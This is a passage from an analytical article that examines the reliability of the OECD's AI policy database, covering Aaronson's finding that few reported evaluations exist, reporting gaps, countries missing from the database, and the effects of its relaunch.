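The number of duplicates counted may be too low. Argentina and Germany had each entered an initiative twice with the same title and description, which is easy to spot. But Australia had entered its AI PhD scholarships twice with different titles and descriptions. Poland had two entries called "Policy for AI Development in Poland" with different dates, and Aaronson did not count them as duplicates.

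Governments had marked 48 of the 780 initiatives as evaluated. Aaronson found four evaluations.

| Result for initiatives marked as evaluated | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation found | 4 |
| Evaluation in progress, with no method given | 3 |
| No link to an evaluation | 27 |
| Link to a report that was not an evaluation | 8 |
| Link to an error page | 3 |
| Link to a government website without the evaluation | 2 |
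| Document that Aaronson could not translate | 1 |
| Total | 48 |

Her headline figure is that governments had evaluated 0.49% of their programmes, or four out of 814. That total includes the blank and duplicate entries. Excluding them leaves 780 programmes and raises the share to 0.51%. Her definition of an evaluation affects the share more, because she required a clear method. If the eight reports and the three evaluations in progress also count, the share rises to 1.9%, which is still very low.

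However, 0.49% is a poor estimate of how often governments evaluate AI policy. It includes only evaluations that governments reported and Aaronson could find. She obtained the Norwegian one by email because the link in the database did not lead to it. There may also be evaluations for some of the 27 initiatives without a link, and for initiatives that nobody marked as evaluated.

Only one of the four evaluations covered an AI programme, the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. The others covered Genome Canada, which funds genomics research, Denmark's general innovation fund, and Norway's data protection authority as it was in 2011. Aaronson found all four useful and broadly credible, but she could not establish that three of them were independent. CIFAR, which leads the Canadian strategy, evaluated it with the consultancy Accenture.

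Accenture and CIFAR published that evaluation in October 2020, but the Navigator's entry for the strategy has "No" in the field for public results. Unless the field refers to a later evaluation, the entry is wrong, and the error may have carried over from before the relaunch.

### How the OECD replied

In comments on a draft of Aaronson's paper, OECD staff said most of the initiatives had started in 2019 or 2020, so it might be too early to evaluate them. They also said they encourage countries to evaluate their own initiatives and to think about what data they will need.

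Aaronson answered that governments had started some of the programmes decades earlier and had had plenty of time. Her examples were the Italian programme from 1969 and a Belgian research centre from 1984. But these cases are unusual, and the start dates can be misleading. She noted that the Italian research consortium began in 1969, but its supercomputing centre, the subject of the entry, was probably newer.

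The OECD's explanation was reasonable in 2022 but is much less convincing now that initiatives from 2019 and 2020 are six or seven years old. In its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD still described evaluation of national strategies as rare.

Aaronson also found inaccurate or outdated information when she compared the database with national websites. She sometimes found no evidence of actions governments had reported, such as public consultations. The three evaluation links that led to error pages came from India, Norway and Sweden. She gave no count of the mismatches with national websites, so her audit can't provide an error rate for the database as a whole.

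OECD staff replied that contact points may not have complete or current information from all the agencies working on AI. They added that some contact points report everything their country is doing while others report less. Aaronson answered that their choices about what to report still reveal what governments consider important.

This answer is weak because a contact point may not know about another ministry's programme, in which case the programme's absence from the database is not evidence of the government's priorities. The OECD's explanation is more plausible, but it is a bigger problem for anyone comparing countries, because it means that the size of the gaps varies from one country to the next.

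### Why Aaronson made her own categories

Aaronson did not use the OECD's types of initiative because she found that the terms were not always clearly defined and some initiatives belonged to several types. She reported no reply from OECD staff on this point.

In her own typology, she put each initiative into one category, such as funded initiatives, advisory bodies or regulatory sandboxes. She acknowledged that her choices might look arbitrary, since a grant programme can pay for both research and cloud computing. She also had to put 100 of the 780 initiatives under "miscellaneous".

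The choice of categories can greatly change the results. Aaronson found 41 initiatives by searching titles for words such as "trustworthy", "responsible" and "ethical", while the OECD listed 170 under its theme of values-based principles for trustworthy AI. The OECD's approach includes measures that a title search misses, such as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, but it also relies on broader judgements about which initiatives fit the theme.

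The word "strategy" causes a similar problem. Aaronson counted 174 strategies from 62 governments, or almost three each, because she included any planning document from a government body. That total is far higher than the number of countries with a national AI strategy.

### Why counting initiatives misleads

Every entry counts as one initiative, whatever its size. New Zealand's national AI strategy counts the same as *Government Chief Digital Officer Leadership on AI in Public Sector* (2025), which covers one official's role in guiding the country's public service on AI.

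Governments also differ in how much they report. In Aaronson's data, the EU had the most initiatives with 58, followed by the United States with 55. Aaronson described most of the countries with many entries as highly competitive in AI research and services, with Colombia as an exception. Colombia had 29 entries and Singapore had 25, but this may only mean that Colombia's contact point was more thorough.

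International agreements help reveal under-reporting because every participant could list them. Only Argentina and Egypt had listed their part in UNESCO's work on an agreement on ethical AI, and only Chile had listed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a trade agreement. Denmark had listed a declaration on AI in the Nordic-Baltic region. Aaronson noted that many other countries took part in such activities without reporting them.

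Differences between groups are hard to interpret. In the OECD's figures for January 2024, for example, the 46 Adherents and the EU had reported 850 of the 1,020 initiatives, or about 18 each. If the EU is one of the 70 jurisdictions in the database, the other 23 had the remaining 170, or about seven each.

Countries that adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI may simply have more AI policies than other countries. Most are wealthy, and many published their strategies early. But they also have more reason to report their policies, because the OECD uses the database to monitor how they carry out the Recommendation. Most are OECD members, whose officials are likely to be familiar with its surveys.

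Differences in reporting alone could produce the same figures. If every government had 24 AI policies, and Adherents reported three quarters of theirs while other governments reported three in ten, the averages would still be 18 and about seven. The database can't be used to separate the two explanations because nobody knows how many policies each government left unreported. A lack of AI activity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the other governments include China and India.

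### Warnings from the STIP survey

The STIP survey is separate, but it also depends on governments describing their own policies. In *Overarching analysis of the 2025 EC-OECD STIP Survey data*, Tomoe, Howoldt and colleagues (2025) warned that data quality varies by country, even though the OECD and the Commission give detailed guidance and edit the answers. They also advised care with totals because initiatives differ in scope and scale.

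The STIP organisers publish a scorecard for each country that compares its number of initiatives, and the types of information missing from them, with those of the median country. Readers can see when a country reports unusually few initiatives, though a low number could mean either few policies or poor reporting. The OECD does not appear to publish similar scorecards for the AI database.

The STIP results also show how much reporting can change. The median country had 81 initiatives in 2017 and 113 in 2023. *Overarching analysis of the 2023 EC-OECD STIP Survey data* (Barreneche, 2023) describes this as an increase in the level of reporting. The share of initiatives with a budget estimate rose from 53% to 74% over the same period, and then to 81% in 2025. The rise in initiatives is therefore at least partly due to better reporting rather than new policy. These percentages don't apply to the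 AI database, though its growth also partly reflects better data collection.

### Which countries are missing

Readers can test the database's coverage against a separate search for national AI strategies. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Benjamin Faveri and Brie Bhasin checked 205 states, including some that are not UN members, and found that 95 had published a national AI strategy by the end of 2025. They counted only documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country, so a digital strategy with a chapter on AI did not qualify.

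Faveri and Bhasin wrote that existing lists, including the one on OECD.AI, were either outdated or defined a national AI strategy differently, but they also searched those lists. Their results can still reveal countries that the OECD missed, but because the search drew partly on the OECD's data, agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

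The appendix to their paper names only 93 countries with a strategy. It lists 32 with one in progress, compared with 30 in the text, so two countries are probably in the wrong row. New Zealand is likely one of them. The appendix lists its strategy as in progress, but the government published it on 8 July 2025, as RNZ reported in *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025).

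In December 2024, the old database covered 69 countries, the EU and the African Union, according to its front page, *National AI policies & strategies* (2021). The following comparison of that list with the 93 countries in the appendix uses the Adherents as of December 2023.

| Countries with a strategy in the appendix | In the old database | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adherents | 45 | 0 |
| Other countries | 17 | 31 |
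| Total | 62 | 31 |

None of the missing countries was an Adherent. Eleven were in Africa, 17 were in Asia and the Middle East, and the other three were the Dominican Republic, Jamaica and Russia. Their absence would not have affected a comparison of OECD members, but a regional comparison of Africa or Asia would have left out many of the countries with strategies.

Some of the 31 may have published their strategies in 2025, after the date of the database's list, but this can't explain all the gaps. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, a case study from a workshop in Nairobi, dates the strategies of Benin, Ghana and Senegal to 2023, and those of Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania and Zambia to 2024.

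The same case study shows that researchers can disagree about which countries have a strategy at all. Its list, which runs to April 2026, includes Libya, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. Faveri and Bhasin found no strategy in Libya and classed the other two countries' strategies as in progress. They counted South Africa as having a strategy, while the OECD described it as having a policy framework with a strategy still under development. The OECD's list is also inconsistent, since it places Lesotho both among the countries that have adopted a strategy and among those still developing one.

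The Navigator has filled some of the gaps, and now has entries for Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia and Pakistan. But the 69 countries in the old database and the 31 missing ones add up to 100, and in April 2026 the OECD still said the Navigator covered "more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations". Many of the missing countries therefore probably still had no entry. The Navigator's front page invites readers to report missing policies.

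### What the relaunch changed

For policies added since July 2025, the relaunched database lets readers compare a policy's date with the date it was entered. New Zealand's contact point added *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, "Investing with Confidence"* (2025) four months after the government published it. Ethiopia's contact point added the country's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) in April 2026, almost two years after the government issued it in June 2024. Two entries can't establish a typical delay, but they show that a comparison of recent policies could depend heavily on how quickly each government reports.

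An OECD analyst updated the Ethiopian entry five days after the contact point added it, so review after publication can be quick.

OECD analysts can also add policies that governments have not reported. An analyst created the entry for the *Pakistan Digital Authority (PDA)* (2026), a public body that oversees digital policy, including AI. These additions make the database less dependent on contact points, but a country's number of entries now depends partly on where analysts have looked.

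The start year field is also ambiguous. The *AI initiatives from Côte d'Ivoire* page describes the country's strategy as published in 2024 but gives 2025 as the start year. The *AI governance in Africa* case study also dates it to 2025. A strategy can start in a different year from its publication, but readers who want to put countries' strategies in chronological order need to know which year the field contains.

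Some entries also have an unclear connection to AI. The only initiative listed on *AI initiatives from Armenia* is a general digital agenda, and its short description covers infrastructure, skills and cyber security but doesn't mention AI. Such entries could make a country appear to have an AI policy when it has only a digital one.

The relaunch did not change the basic method either. Governments still decide what to report and can mark a policy as evaluated without providing the evaluation. Aaronson had suggested that governments review one another's major AI programmes, as they already do through the OECD for development aid. The OECD did not mention any such reviews when it announced the relaunch.

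Missing policies are also hard to confirm, because a country's list can omit policies that are in the database. In September 2026, *AI initiatives from Pakistan* listed the digital authority and a cloud computing policy from the province of Sindh, but not the national *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2025* from Pakistan's IT ministry. This may be a serious gap in the database, or only in the list. *AI initiatives from New Zealand* listed only the national strategy, even though the Navigator also has entries for the chief digital officer's role and the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand*. Users should therefore search for a policy by name before concluding that the database lacks it, and check the government's own website before concluding that the country has no such policy.
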